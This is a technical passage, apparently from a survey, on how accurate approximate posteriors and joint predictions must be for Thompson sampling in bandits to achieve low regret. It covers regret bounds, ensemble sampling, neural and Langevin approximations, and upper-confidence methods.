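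By the chain rule, the information gained at successive steps adds up to what the agent has learned about the target. This can't exceed ln K nats, or 2.3 nats for ten actions, because the target is one of K actions. The sum of the square roots is largest when the agent gains the same amount at every step, which gives T × √(K/2 × ln K/T), the first term of the bound.

### The bound in numbers

For K = 10 and T = 10,000, the first term is 339, or 0.034 per step. Keeping each of the other terms to 0.01 per step requires τ = 500,000, so the agent would have to imagine five million outcomes before every action. It also requires the divergence of the entire table to stay below ε = 0.00005 nats. The total regret bound is then 539.

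Very small errors exceed that limit. Suppose one action either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. An agent that gives "always pays" a probability of 0.505 is off by half a percentage point, which is enough to reach the limit. An agent that gives it 0.9 has a divergence of 0.51 nats, which makes the bound useless because it allows a loss of 1 per step. Yet that mistaken belief lowers the regret in the bandit with one unknown action.

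Part of the requirement on τ comes from a loose step in the proof. Wen and colleagues bound the largest of K errors by the sum of all K, which gives K/√(2τ). The square root of the sum of the errors' squares is also an upper bound, and it gives the smaller √(K/(2τ)).

| Imagined outcomes per action (τ), K = 10 | Loss per step in the published bound | Loss per step with the tighter step |
|---|---|---|
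| 10 | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 500,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The tighter step also matters when there are many actions. Wen and colleagues write that predicting on the order of K steps ahead is enough for efficient exploration, but their bound keeps the loss per step constant only if τ grows with the square of K. With the tighter step, τ only needs to grow in proportion to K.

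The theorem doesn't explain the performance of the neural networks tested so far. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* scores joint predictions of ten outcomes in total, whereas the theorem's table has ten outcomes for every action even at τ = 10. With τ = 10 and ten actions, even the tighter bound allows a loss of 0.71 per step, while choosing at random loses only 0.41 if payoff rates are uniformly distributed. The theorem does establish that joint accuracy is the right kind of quantity to improve, because driving ε to zero and τ to infinity recovers the guarantee for exact Thompson sampling.

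### Whether joint accuracy is necessary

The 2023 paper's phrase "both necessary and sufficient" overstates what these results prove. The sufficiency result holds for rewards of 0 or 1, regret averaged over the prior, and an agent whose predictions are accurate at every step. It also assumes the exact inference in step 2 of the algorithm, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge can require a lot of computation.

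Much of the guarantee comes from that inference, as the bandit with one unknown action shows. The prior identifies which action is unknown. With τ = 1, the agent imagines one outcome for each action. The prior fixes the known actions' rates at 0.5 whatever outcomes the agent imagines, and an imagined success or failure sets the unknown action's rate to 1 or 0. This is exactly Thompson sampling. So predictions of one outcome per action are enough in this example if the agent also has the prior. The agent that fails with marginal predictions doesn't have it.

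Accurate joint predictions are necessary in the sense that accurate marginal predictions sometimes fail, as the example proves. But an agent with inaccurate joint predictions does not always do worse, as the agent with the 0.9 belief shows.

A more useful version considers every possible decision. Suppose an agent's joint prediction has a total variation distance of δ from the correct one. Then the agent underestimates the probability of some event by δ. If it must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and a sure payment slightly above the probability it gives the event, it takes the sure payment and loses almost δ on average. The worst loss over all one-time decisions is therefore between δ and 2δ, so an agent that has to be ready for any decision needs accurate joint predictions. The KL divergence is stricter than this requires, since it becomes infinite if the agent rules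 out even a very rare outcome.

This argument doesn't carry over to an agent facing one particular bandit. Wen and colleagues conjecture that a result similar to theirs about memory holds for bandits, but leave the analysis to future work. An exact analogue of the theorem would be false. If one action is known always to give a reward of 1, an agent can take it forever, with no regret, and forget everything about the others. It can do this because it chooses its actions, whereas an agent predicting a stream of inputs must handle whatever arrives.

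A bandit version would therefore have to count only the information relevant to choosing an action. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) supports this with a regret bound that depends on the information content of any chosen target action, which can be much simpler than the best action. The usual bound can be too loose to be of much use in a complex environment with many actions, because identifying the best one can require a lot of information.

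Some later results prove that a bandit agent needs information to perform well. *On Bits and Bandits* (2024) shows that an agent that gathers at most R bits has a worst-case regret of at least the order of √(T × K × log K / R), so cutting R to a quarter doubles this minimum. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) comes closer to the conjecture because it also limits the agent's memory. In the proof, half of the K actions form a hidden set, and any agent that meets the regret guarantee must encode on the order of K bits about that set. But an agent that works in B batches and keeps W bits of memory can encode at most about B × W bits, so B or W must be large when K is large.

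Both results concern information about the environment. An agent could store that information as a list of counts without producing a joint prediction, so neither result proves that joint predictions must be accurate.

### Later proofs

Wen and colleagues also conjecture that a simpler algorithm would have a similar regret bound. Instead of doing the computationally intensive inference in step 2, the agent would average each action's imagined outcomes and take the action with the highest average.

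Their own proof establishes this with one change. Let the learning target be the action with the highest average in a table drawn from the true environment. The best action's average equals its true rate in expectation, and the target's average is at least as high. The target's expected shortfall from the best action is therefore no more than the expected amount by which its average exceeds its true rate. That amount is at most √(K/(4τ)). The rest of the proof is unchanged. With ten actions, bounding the loss by 0.01 per step requires τ = 25,000.

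Averaging needs larger tables than exact inference in some problems. For example, in the bandit with one unknown action among 1,000, the agent may have learned that the unknown action always pays. With τ = 10, at least one of the 999 known actions also has ten imagined successes out of ten in 62% of steps. If ties go to the known action, the agent loses about 0.31 per step indefinitely. With τ = 20, the loss falls to 0.0005. Two rewards are enough to tell the actions apart, but an agent that averaged two imagined rewards would nearly always pick a known action.

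Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, prove a bound for an agent of this averaging type. A sequence model generates the rewards that the agent hasn't seen, one at a time, with each new reward conditional on the earlier ones. The agent averages the observed and generated rewards for each action and takes the action with the highest average. The total regret is at most

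√(½ × K × T × ln K) + T × √(K/2 × excess loss).

The excess loss is the amount by which the model's log-loss on a sequence of T rewards from one action exceeds the lowest possible. It equals the KL divergence between the model's joint prediction of the sequence and the correct one.

Wen's theorem requires accurate predictions after every history that the agent's own choices produce. Cai and colleagues point out that a low loss on validation data doesn't obviously ensure this, but they prove that it does when the actions are independent and the order of an action's rewards doesn't matter. By the chain rule, the total divergence for a table of rewards is the same regardless of the order in which the agent reveals the rewards, so the agent's choices can't magnify the model's errors. Under any method of choosing actions, the expected divergence of the generated table from the correct one is at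 most K times the excess loss.

The required accuracy is still very high. For ten actions and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the excess loss must be at most 0.00002 nats over the whole sequence. Cai and colleagues give an example in which a wrong prior causes a constant loss per step, so the penalty does not always disappear with time. In their news recommendation simulations, generating 500 rewards per action did about as well as generating all the missing ones, although the calculation above gave 25,000.

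Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend the approach to contextual bandits, where the agent sees information such as a user's characteristics before each choice. Their agent fills in the missing outcomes, fits a rule for choosing actions to the completed data, and follows that rule for the current user. They adapt the bounding techniques of Wen and colleagues, and the penalty per step has the same form, √(2 × excess loss), with the loss now summed over actions. The first term of the bound depends on how uncertain the best rule's choices are for the users who arrive, so useful prior information, such as an article's text, reduces the bound.

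Both extensions assume independent actions when the model is imperfect, so they support the need for accurate joint predictions of repeated outcomes, object (b). Of the three bandit bounds, only Wen's covers approximate predictions of dependent actions.

Wen and colleagues also conjecture an extension to reinforcement learning, in which an action changes the situation the agent faces next. Zhang and colleagues leave this extension to future work. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) proves a related result for an agent that draws a model of the environment at the start of each episode and plans with it. If the approximate posterior has a KL divergence of ε from the true one, in either direction, the extra regret in that episode is at most proportional to the episode's length times √ε. If the divergence falls in inverse proportion to the number of episodes, total regret grows only slightly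 faster than the square root of time. This condition applies to the posterior over whole environments, so it is at least as demanding as accuracy on any finite set of predictions. A guarantee based on finite joint predictions, like Wen's theorem for bandits, would be easier to check with data.

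## When an inaccurate posterior fails and when it still works

The bound of Wen and colleagues allows an agent to lose up to √(2ε) per step when its joint predictions have a KL divergence of ε. Agents can actually incur some of this loss. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that a small error can make an agent lose a fixed amount at every step indefinitely. Other analyses, however, prove low regret for agents with much larger posterior errors. These agents' errors shrink as data accumulate, and the agents keep trying actions that might be the best.

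### Two directions of error

Phan and colleagues compare posteriors with the α-divergence, a family of error measures with an adjustable number α. For a true posterior with density p and an approximation with density q, it is

D = (1 − ∫ p^α × q^(1−α)) / (α × (1 − α)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence with the true distribution first, the direction used so far. As α approaches 0, it becomes the KL divergence with the approximation first. A large α heavily penalizes leaving out values the true posterior allows, so the best approximation spreads out to cover them all, while a small α heavily penalizes including values the true posterior has ruled out, so the approximation concentrates on the posterior's main peak.

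For example, suppose an approximation always gives the worse of two actions a 10% chance of being the better one, while the true posterior becomes more and more certain that it isn't.

| True posterior probability that the worse action is best | Divergence at α = 1 | Divergence at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| One in a trillion | 0.11 | 2.44 |

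The error looks small and constant at α = 1 but grows without limit at α = 0. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one, usually minimizes the divergence at α = 0, while expectation propagation aims to minimize the divergence at α = 1.

### Draws that are too wide or too narrow

Phan and colleagues simulated two actions with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.2. The prior favored the worse action, with a mean of 0.9 for it, 0.1 for the better one, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One agent drew from the exact posterior. A second used standard deviations 4.5 times the correct ones, an error of 2 nats at α = 1, and a third used standard deviations 0.3 times the correct ones, an error of 1.5 nats at α = 0. Over 1,000 runs of 100 steps, both approximate agents had more regret than the exact one.

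The wide agent loses because it explores too much, and the narrow agent because it explores too little. On the first step, the exact agent tries the better action 13% of the time, the wide agent 40%, and the narrow agent less than 0.01%. Once experience has lowered the worse action's estimate to about 0.5, the exact agent tries the better action on about a fifth of its steps. The narrow agent tries it about once in 260 steps, although a single reward of 0.6 would raise its estimate for the better action from 0.1 to 0.53.

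The wide agent's regret per step eventually falls to zero, because its standard deviation shrinks with more data even though it is always 4.5 times the true posterior's. The agent needs about twenty times as much data to tell the two actions apart. Its divergence from the true posterior stays at 2 nats throughout.

### A small error that never shrinks

An agent with a much smaller divergence can do much worse. Phan and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers two actions and any α above zero. At each step, the agent starts from the exact posterior and reduces the probability of every environment in which the better action is ahead to 1/r of its exact value, where r is slightly above 1. It gives the freed probability to the environments in which the worse action is ahead. However many observations it has made, it then picks the worse action with probability at least 1 − 1/r. At α = 1, the divergence is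 never more than ln r.

An agent with an error of ε nats can therefore lose at least Δ(1 − e^(−ε)) per step, where Δ is the gap between the two mean rewards. Forced exploration can't prevent this loss, because the agent distorts every new posterior in the same way. Its regret is linear even if it samples this way for only the first tenth of the steps and then acts perfectly. Phan and colleagues stress that low regret is still possible with such an error, but that a small divergence alone doesn't guarantee it.

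The table sets this lower bound, for a gap of 1, beside the √(2ε) in the bound for joint predictions.

| ε, in nats | Loss per step that Theorem 1 makes possible | Loss per step that the upper bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Both bounds grow linearly with the number of steps if ε stays constant, so guaranteeing that regret per step vanishes requires ε to fall towards zero. The bounds differ on how small ε must be. An ε of 0.00005 always keeps the loss below 0.01 per step, but an ε above about 0.01 does not always do so.

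The gap between them comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is nearly exact when the true posterior is split evenly between two options and loose when it puts all its probability on one. Shifting 5% of the probability gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats in the first case and 0.051 nats in the second. Theorem 1 describes the loss once the true posterior has settled.

Phan and colleagues require the error in the distribution over mean rewards to stay below ε at every step, while Wen and colleagues measure the average error in predictions of a finite table of outcomes. The first requirement is stricter, because simulating outcomes from a sampled environment can't increase the KL divergence. The agent in Theorem 1 therefore has a joint-prediction error of at most ε for every τ, yet its regret is still linear. So a better proof might replace √(2ε) with something closer to ε, but it could not remove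 a loss that grows with time.

An approximate posterior may predict well even when its divergence from the true posterior is large. A finite collection of models, for example, gives all its probability to a few points, so its divergence at α = 1 from any smooth posterior is infinite. Its predictions of ten outcomes may still be nearly right.

Theorem 1 doesn't isolate errors in the dependence between actions. Suppose the data have fixed the two mean rewards at almost exactly 0.6 and 0.5. If the per-action posteriors (b) are correct, the first action has the higher draw in every pair, however the draws depend on each other. So an agent that picks the second action 10% of the time must have at least one wrong per-action posterior.

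### An agent that never finds out

Theorem 2 covers the opposite failure, for any α below 1. Suppose a company compares its old product with a new version, and the difference in quality is independent of how good the old one is. Selling the old product then gives no information about whether the new one is better. If the prior gives the old product a 90% chance of being better, an approximation that gives the new version no chance has a divergence of only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, at α = 0. Sampling from this approximation always picks the old product, so the company never learns anything that would increase the divergence. If the new version is better, the company loses the full difference in quality at every step. Exact Thompson sampling would try the new version 10% of the time at first and soon find out that it is better.

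Missing data cause this failure, so forcing the agent to collect them can fix it. In Theorem 3, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with a probability p that falls to zero over time, but slowly enough that the total number of random steps grows without limit. With p = 1/t at step t, about ten of the first 10,000 steps are random on average. For α ≤ 0, regret is then sublinear however large the constant ε is, under mild conditions on the prior and rewards.

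The random steps make the true posterior concentrate on the best action. If the approximation kept choosing actions that the posterior had ruled out, the divergence at α ≤ 0 would become infinite, so a finite bound on the divergence forces the approximation to concentrate on the best action too, though possibly slowly. With an error of 2 nats at α = 0, the approximation can still pick wrong actions 18% of the time when the posterior gives them a probability of one in a million, and 8% of the time at one in a trillion. The theorem guarantees that regret per step vanishes, but gives no rate.

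### Fifty actions

Phan and colleagues then tested two practical approximations, mean-field variational inference and ensemble sampling with five models, on a bandit with 50 actions, over 3,000 steps and 1,000 runs. Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution in which the actions are independent. Ensemble sampling picks a model at random at each step and takes the action that looks best under that model. Exploring at random with probability 50/t at step t lowered the regret of both.

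Two further comparisons showed that the problem was in the data the approximations collected. Their regret fell significantly when they drew from a posterior built on data that exact Thompson sampling had collected, and exact sampling did about as badly as the approximations when its posterior was built on their data.

The mean-field approximation gets the per-action posteriors wrong as well as ignoring the dependence between actions, so its result alone doesn't show that the dependence matters. Minimizing the divergence at α = 0 gives each action the variance it would have if the agent already knew all the other actions' mean rewards. For two actions with a correlation of 0.75, this is 44% of the correct variance. In the simulation, the prior gives the 50 mean rewards correlations of about 0.75, and any 49 of them nearly determine the last. Each action's standard deviation therefore starts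 at roughly 0.04 instead of about 0.58. Minimizing the divergence at α = 1 would have kept the correct variances and lost only the dependence.

The five models in the small ensemble have at most five different top-ranked actions at any one step, so at least 45 of the 50 actions have no chance of selection until the models change.

### How many models an ensemble needs

Theorists have studied ensembles most closely in the linear bandit. Each action there has d numerical features, and its mean reward is the sum of the features multiplied by d unknown weights. Drawing one set of weights gives the mean reward of every action together, so each model in an ensemble is a draw of the kind that object (c) describes. Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, proposed the following procedure:

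1. Draw M sets of weights from the prior.
2. At each step, pick one set at random and take its best action.
3. After seeing the reward, update every set, adding fresh random noise to the reward for each one.

This noise would make each model an exact posterior draw if the actions were fixed in advance. But the models choose the actions that produce their own training data, and they keep the noise from earlier steps, which makes the ensemble hard to analyze. Lu and Van Roy published a proof that the number of models only needs to grow with the logarithm of the time horizon T. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, found a mistake in it. The proof takes the regret of the actions Thompson sampling would choose given the ensemble's history and treats it as the regret of running Thompson sampling from the start. Phan and colleagues had used ensemble sampling as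 an example of their own theorem and inherited the mistake.

Qin and colleagues proved a regret bound that holds for any algorithm. At each step, the bound compares the agent's probability of choosing each action with the probability that the action is the best given the data. The extra regret is proportional to the sum of the distances between these two distributions. Keeping the distances small doesn't require accurate joint predictions. For example, an agent that overestimates every action's mean reward by 0.3 predicts badly but chooses exactly as Thompson sampling would. The joint distribution still matters, because the probability that an action is the best depends on how the actions' rewards vary together.

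For K actions, d features and T steps, their result requires an ensemble of about KT/d models to match Thompson sampling. When K = d, that is one model per step, as many as the draws exact Thompson sampling needs.

### Optimism often enough

In *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) needed far fewer models because their proof uses an argument about optimism, already used for Thompson sampling, instead of comparing the ensemble with the posterior.

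A draw is optimistic if the highest reward under it is at least the true highest reward. The agent takes the action with the highest reward under the draw, so its regret under an optimistic draw is at most the amount by which the draw overestimates that action's reward. If the draw and the true weights lie in the same region, the region's width in that action's direction limits this overestimate. A step can therefore have high regret only if the agent knows little about the action it takes, and taking that action narrows the region.

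Draws that aren't optimistic can add more regret, but if a share p of draws is optimistic, total regret grows by a factor of only about 1/p. The regret bound is proportional to b/p × √(dT), where b is the width of the region. This bound remains useful even if the draws have the wrong shape and their joint predictions are far off, as long as b stays moderate and p stays above some positive constant.

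This reduced the number of models to the order of d log T, but the regret bound was of order d^(5/2)√T. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) improved the bound to d^(3/2)√T, which is standard for Thompson sampling in a fixed linear bandit. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) then reduced the number of models again.

| Analysis | Models needed, up to constants | Regret, ignoring logarithms of T |
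|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | KT/d | √(dT log K), averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | d log T | d^(5/2)√T |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d log T | d^(3/2)√T |
| Hwang and Oh | d log d + d log log T | d^(3/2)√T, or d√(T log K) with K actions |

Hwang and Oh's algorithm replaces the ensemble's accumulated noise with fresh noise whenever the agent's information in some direction has doubled. With 10 features and their smallest allowed setting, this happens at most 37 times in 10,000 steps. Increasing the number of steps T from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles log T but adds only 0.7 to log log T. In their experiments, the algorithm matched the regret of existing methods with substantially fewer models and less computing time. But each refresh uses the linear model's exact covariance matrix, and no such matrix is readily available for a large neural network.

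An ensemble can't be much smaller than d. Janz and colleagues (2026) prove that, on some problems, an agent with d/2 models or fewer loses at least a quarter of a reward unit per step with probability at least one half. If every vector of length 1 is an allowed action, the agent only takes actions that are linear combinations of the models' initial weights. With d/2 models, these actions all lie in a space with at most half the dimensions, and the agent does badly because the best action usually lies largely outside that space.

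The constants in these theorems are too large for practical use. With 10 features, 10,000 steps and a 1% failure parameter, the 2026 theorem requires about 276,000 models. It also requires much more noise than the posterior warrants, so that in every direction at least a tenth of the models are optimistic. The draws here are about 480 times too wide at the start and 600 times too wide at the end. Even with infinitely many models, the KL divergence from the true posterior would be nearly 60 nats. Wen's bound on the loss per step would then be about 11, although the loss can never exceed 1. Regret is still sublinear because the draws narrow as data accumulates.

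This inflation increases regret by a factor of √d over the best algorithms for linear bandits, which achieve about d√T. Exact Thompson sampling is also available in problems this simple. The 2023 paper acknowledges that ensembles have no clear advantage in the linear case, and treats it as a test of methods that people use with neural networks.

Langevin sampling also draws whole environments. It starts from some set of weights and repeatedly takes a small step that makes the data more probable, plus random noise. After enough steps, the weights are close to a posterior draw. If the agent always stops at the same distance from the posterior, Theorem 1's problem returns. At a total variation distance of δ, the draw can have probability δ of favoring an action that the data have ruled out, which can increase expected regret by as much as δ × Δ each time the agent acts. Guaranteeing sublinear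 regret therefore requires the sampling error to shrink as the posterior narrows. This takes more computation, because a narrower posterior requires smaller Langevin steps and each step has more data to process.

### Drawing each action separately

In the optimism argument, the agent doesn't need to draw all the rewards together. In *Neural Thompson Sampling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) proved a regret bound for NeuralTS, an algorithm that draws each action's reward independently. A neural network supplies the mean of each draw. To set the variance, the algorithm describes each action by how the network's output for it would respond to small changes in the weights. An action's variance is low if the agent has already taken actions with similar descriptions.

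NeuralTS thus accounts for the dependence between actions when it updates its posterior, but not when it draws samples. It relies on (b), and (c) affects only the update. One of the agents in the shared-mean problem did the same.

The regret bound is of order d̃√T, where d̃ is the effective dimension, a measure of how many independent directions the observed actions cover. The proof requires the best action's draw to exceed its true mean reward, up to the network's approximation error, at least 5% of the time. Inflating the variance ensures this, as in the ensemble proofs.

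When each action's value is drawn independently, the highest of the K draws can lie far above its mean. The proof accounts for this with an extra factor of √(4 log T + 2 log K). For 10,000 steps, this factor rises from 6.4 with ten actions to 8.0 with a million. Ignoring dependence in the draw therefore does little harm in this analysis, provided the update accounts for that dependence.

The guarantee covers only networks far wider than those used in practice. For T steps and K actions, the required width grows at least as fast as T^6 × K^6. Ignoring constants, that is 10^30 for 10,000 steps and ten actions. Zhang and colleagues used a width of 100 in their experiments. They attribute the gap to the theory of very wide networks, which treats a network almost as a linear model.

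The approach of using only per-action draws has been extended to other kinds of reward. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) includes a variant that samples a score for each action separately. Its proof follows the same steps, showing that with constant probability the best action's score beats the scores of all the clearly inferior actions.

### Choosing by an upper limit

Upper-confidence methods are the strongest example of per-action posteriors being enough. The agent computes a plausible upper limit for each action's mean reward, such as the mean plus two standard deviations, and takes the action with the highest limit. It makes no random draw, so its choice does not depend on how the actions vary together.

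In the bandit with one unknown action, the upper limit for that action is above 0.5, so the agent tries it at once. This is the best plan, with half the expected regret of exact Thompson sampling. With the shared-mean actions, all hundred risky actions have the same upper limit, so their number doesn't matter. If the agent applies each result to all of them, the posterior mean stays at −1, and the upper limit is two standard deviations above the mean, the agent takes three risky actions and then stops, compared with about ten when it used separate random draws.

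In linear bandits, upper-confidence algorithms such as OFUL and LinUCB with suitably chosen confidence limits have regret of order d√T, ignoring logarithms. The proofs above give a larger bound, d^(3/2)√T, for Thompson sampling and ensembles. Both results are for a fixed environment, which may be the worst case. Exact Thompson sampling has a smaller bound, √(dT log K), when regret is averaged over the prior.

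These methods still need to account for dependence between actions when they update. LinUCB narrows the limits of all similar actions after each reward. Otherwise it would have to explore a thousand similar ads one by one. LinUCB also needs limits that are neither too low nor much too high. An agent with limits as narrow as those of the under-dispersed agent in Phan and colleagues' example would get stuck in the same way.

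A joint draw can save computation when there are very many actions. In the example of the commuter choosing among 184,756 routes, an agent that draws one delay for every road can find the best route under those delays with an ordinary shortest-path search. An upper-confidence agent can't use that search because the upper limit for a route is not the sum of the limits for its roads. If the agent instead uses an ensemble and takes the highest prediction of any model as the limit, Janz and colleagues (2026) point out that it needs a separate search for every model at each step, while choosing a model at random requires only one search.

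### Predictions without a posterior

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, proved that an adversary can choose inputs and rewards that make the published regret bounds for NeuralTS and its upper-confidence counterpart, NeuralUCB, grow linearly with the number of steps T. This happens because the effective dimension, which should stay small, can grow with T. The guarantees are therefore empty in the worst case, but this doesn't prove that the algorithms themselves fail.

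Deb and colleagues' alternative uses no posterior. The network predicts each action's expected loss. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest predicted loss and tries each other action with a probability that falls as its predicted loss rises. Foster and Rakhlin had proved that the regret of such a rule depends on how good the predictions are over time. Deb and colleagues add a small random perturbation to the network's output to improve that guarantee. The regret is then of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, even with adversarial inputs, though the network must again be very wide.

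This agent makes only marginal predictions, object (a), and its regret is still sublinear. Marginal predictions are therefore enough to learn eventually, if the agent explores by a suitable rule and its predictions keep improving. The drawback is the factor of √K, which arises because the agent can't tell an action it has tried a thousand times from one it has never tried when both have the same prediction. In the bandit with one unknown action among a thousand, it has to search for that action at random, so its expected regret is at least 250.

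## How neural networks stand in for a posterior

No one can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a neural network of useful size. Practical agents use approximations that require less computation, and these differ in their joint predictions as well as in how much computation they need.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

For a neural network, a plausible model of the world is one setting of all the weights, w. Bayes' rule gives the probability density of each setting:

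p(w | data) = p(data | w) × p(w) / p(data).

The top of the fraction takes only one pass through the data. The bottom, p(data), is the average of p(data | w) over every setting the prior allows. For a Bernoulli bandit, the Beta formula already accounts for this average, but neural networks have no such formula. Trying ten values for each weight would take 10^100 passes through the data for a network with only 100 weights, and modern networks have millions.

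Sampling methods avoid p(data), because it cancels when they compare two settings. The most accurate of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records where it ends up. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it on networks that classify images and film reviews, using 512 of Google's TPU chips, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes their experiment as the largest of its kind. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. A bandit agent would need far more computation, because every reward changes the posterior. At 10,000 passes per sample, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would need 100 million passes.

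The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units produces about 10^158 copies of each mode. The copies make identical predictions, so a sampler can ignore all but one. But Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found modes that represent different functions even in very simple networks, and argue that a sampler has to cover them all. The problem looks smaller in the larger networks that Izmailov and colleagues studied. For 91% of their image predictions and 98% of their text predictions, one long run captured the variation nearly as well as several runs.

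Even the exact posterior has flaws, because it depends on a prior over weights, and researchers usually pick independent normal distributions for convenience. The networks that Izmailov and colleagues sampled, using a great deal of computation, predicted surprisingly badly when the test data differed from the training data.

### One random index for a whole function

Thompson sampling needs only draws from the posterior, so a stand-in can be any device that turns random numbers into plausible functions. Osband and colleagues call such a device an epistemic neural network. It takes the usual input x and an extra random input, the epistemic index z, and its output is f(x, z). In an ensemble, for example, z is the number of the chosen network. Fixing z gives one complete function of x, which is one draw. The joint prediction for inputs x₁ to x_τ is an average over z:

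P(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over z of [p(y₁ | x₁, z) × p(y₂ | x₂, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z)].

Here p(y | x, z) is the probability the network assigns to label y at input x when the index is z. The outcomes are independent once the index is fixed, so all the dependence between them comes from the shared index.

Suppose the index z is a coin toss. On heads, the network gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 at each of two inputs, and on tails it gives 0.1 at each. The marginal probability of label 1 is therefore 0.5 at each input. If both inputs use the same toss, the probability that both labels are 1 is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. If each input gets its own toss, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, the same as for an ordinary network with those marginals.

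How widely an agent shares the index determines which of the three objects it gets. Drawing a new index for every outcome gives only marginal predictions (a). Drawing one index per action and using it for all of that action's outcomes gives the per-action posteriors (b). Using one index for everything gives the full posterior (c), as far as the network represents it. Standard dropout software, for example, makes this easy to get wrong because it draws new random numbers for every input. An agent that scores several actions in one batch therefore loses the dependence between them unless it uses the same random numbers for the whole batch.

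Sharing an index also matters during training in reinforcement learning. Suppose one situation always leads to another without a reward in between, so the two have the same value. An agent is uncertain about the second value and fits a normal distribution for the first by minimizing the average squared difference between independent draws of the two. This average is the squared difference of the means plus both variances, so the best fit gives the first value a variance of zero. The agent is then certain about the first value but still uncertain about the second, even though the two must be equal. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most variational methods for reinforcement learning used this loss. If both draws use the same index, each function's first value has to match its own second value, so the uncertainty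 carries over to the first value.

### Random weights and random masks

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to fit the data. To draw a network, it adds random noise to the mean of each weight. Each draw fixes the whole network, so its predictions at different inputs depend on each other. This dependence is often wrong, though, because the weights' distributions are independent.

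For example, suppose action 1 has a mean reward of a + b and action 2 has a mean reward of a − b, where the unknown weights a and b each have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent tries action 1 a hundred times, with noise of standard deviation 1, and never tries action 2. The data then determine the sum of a and b but not their difference.

| Standard deviation of the draws | Action 1, tried 100 times | Action 2, never tried |
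|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Independent weights, fitted as in variational inference | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Independent weights, each with its correct variance | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variational fit is as confident about the untried action as about the tried one. Keeping each weight's correct variance instead leaves the agent ten times as uncertain about the tried action as it should be. Neither version can represent that an error in weight a cancels an error in weight b. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested both in a linear bandit with 20 actions. The variational fit even beat the exact posterior, while the version with correct variances did very badly with 30 features because it kept acting on implausible models.

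Variational inference is also hard to tune. Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, had to reduce the penalty for departing from the prior to about a tenth of its usual strength. Even then, variational inference did badly unless the prior standard deviation of the weights was roughly between 0.1 and 0.3.

Dropout is the method that takes the least computation. During training it switches off each unit at random with a fixed probability, and a draw is the network with a random set of units switched off. But the spread of these draws doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that training on many copies of a dataset gives the same distribution of draws as training on one copy.

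They also work out a simple case, in which a network predicts an average reward by adding up d units and keeps each with probability p. The standard deviation of its draws is the mean times √((1 − p)/(dp)). With 100 units and p = 1/2, that is 10% of the mean, however much data the agent has. If two actions have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 and each has its own 100 units, the agent keeps picking the worse action about 10% of the time indefinitely. If an action's observed rewards average zero, its draws have no spread, even after one trial. Later versions of dropout adjust the probability of dropping a unit to the data, but without a guarantee on how fast the approximation improves.

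### Walking through the weights

Langevin sampling differs only slightly from ordinary training. It takes small steps towards more probable weights and adds noise to each one. The stochastic-gradient version computes each step from a small batch of the data. The method uses the current weights as an approximate draw from the posterior. These weights form a complete network, so the joint predictions include dependence across inputs.

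Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics produces biased draws because it skips the test that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses to reject bad moves, and because the choice of batch adds noise. The approximation becomes exact only if the step size shrinks to zero. Consecutive draws are also nearly identical, so an agent that takes only a few steps between actions keeps acting on almost the same network. The algorithm in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) runs a separate phase of sampling after each reward, starting from where the previous phase stopped.

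According to Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, posterior sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as much compute as training but now takes about the same amount, if each run starts from an already trained network. The usual method is to train several networks separately and start a sampling run from each. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) tries to improve this method by connecting the two stages, which most earlier work treated as independent. Sommer and Rügamer list successful runs on networks with 11 to 73 million weights, but concede that no one can guarantee that such a run has converged.

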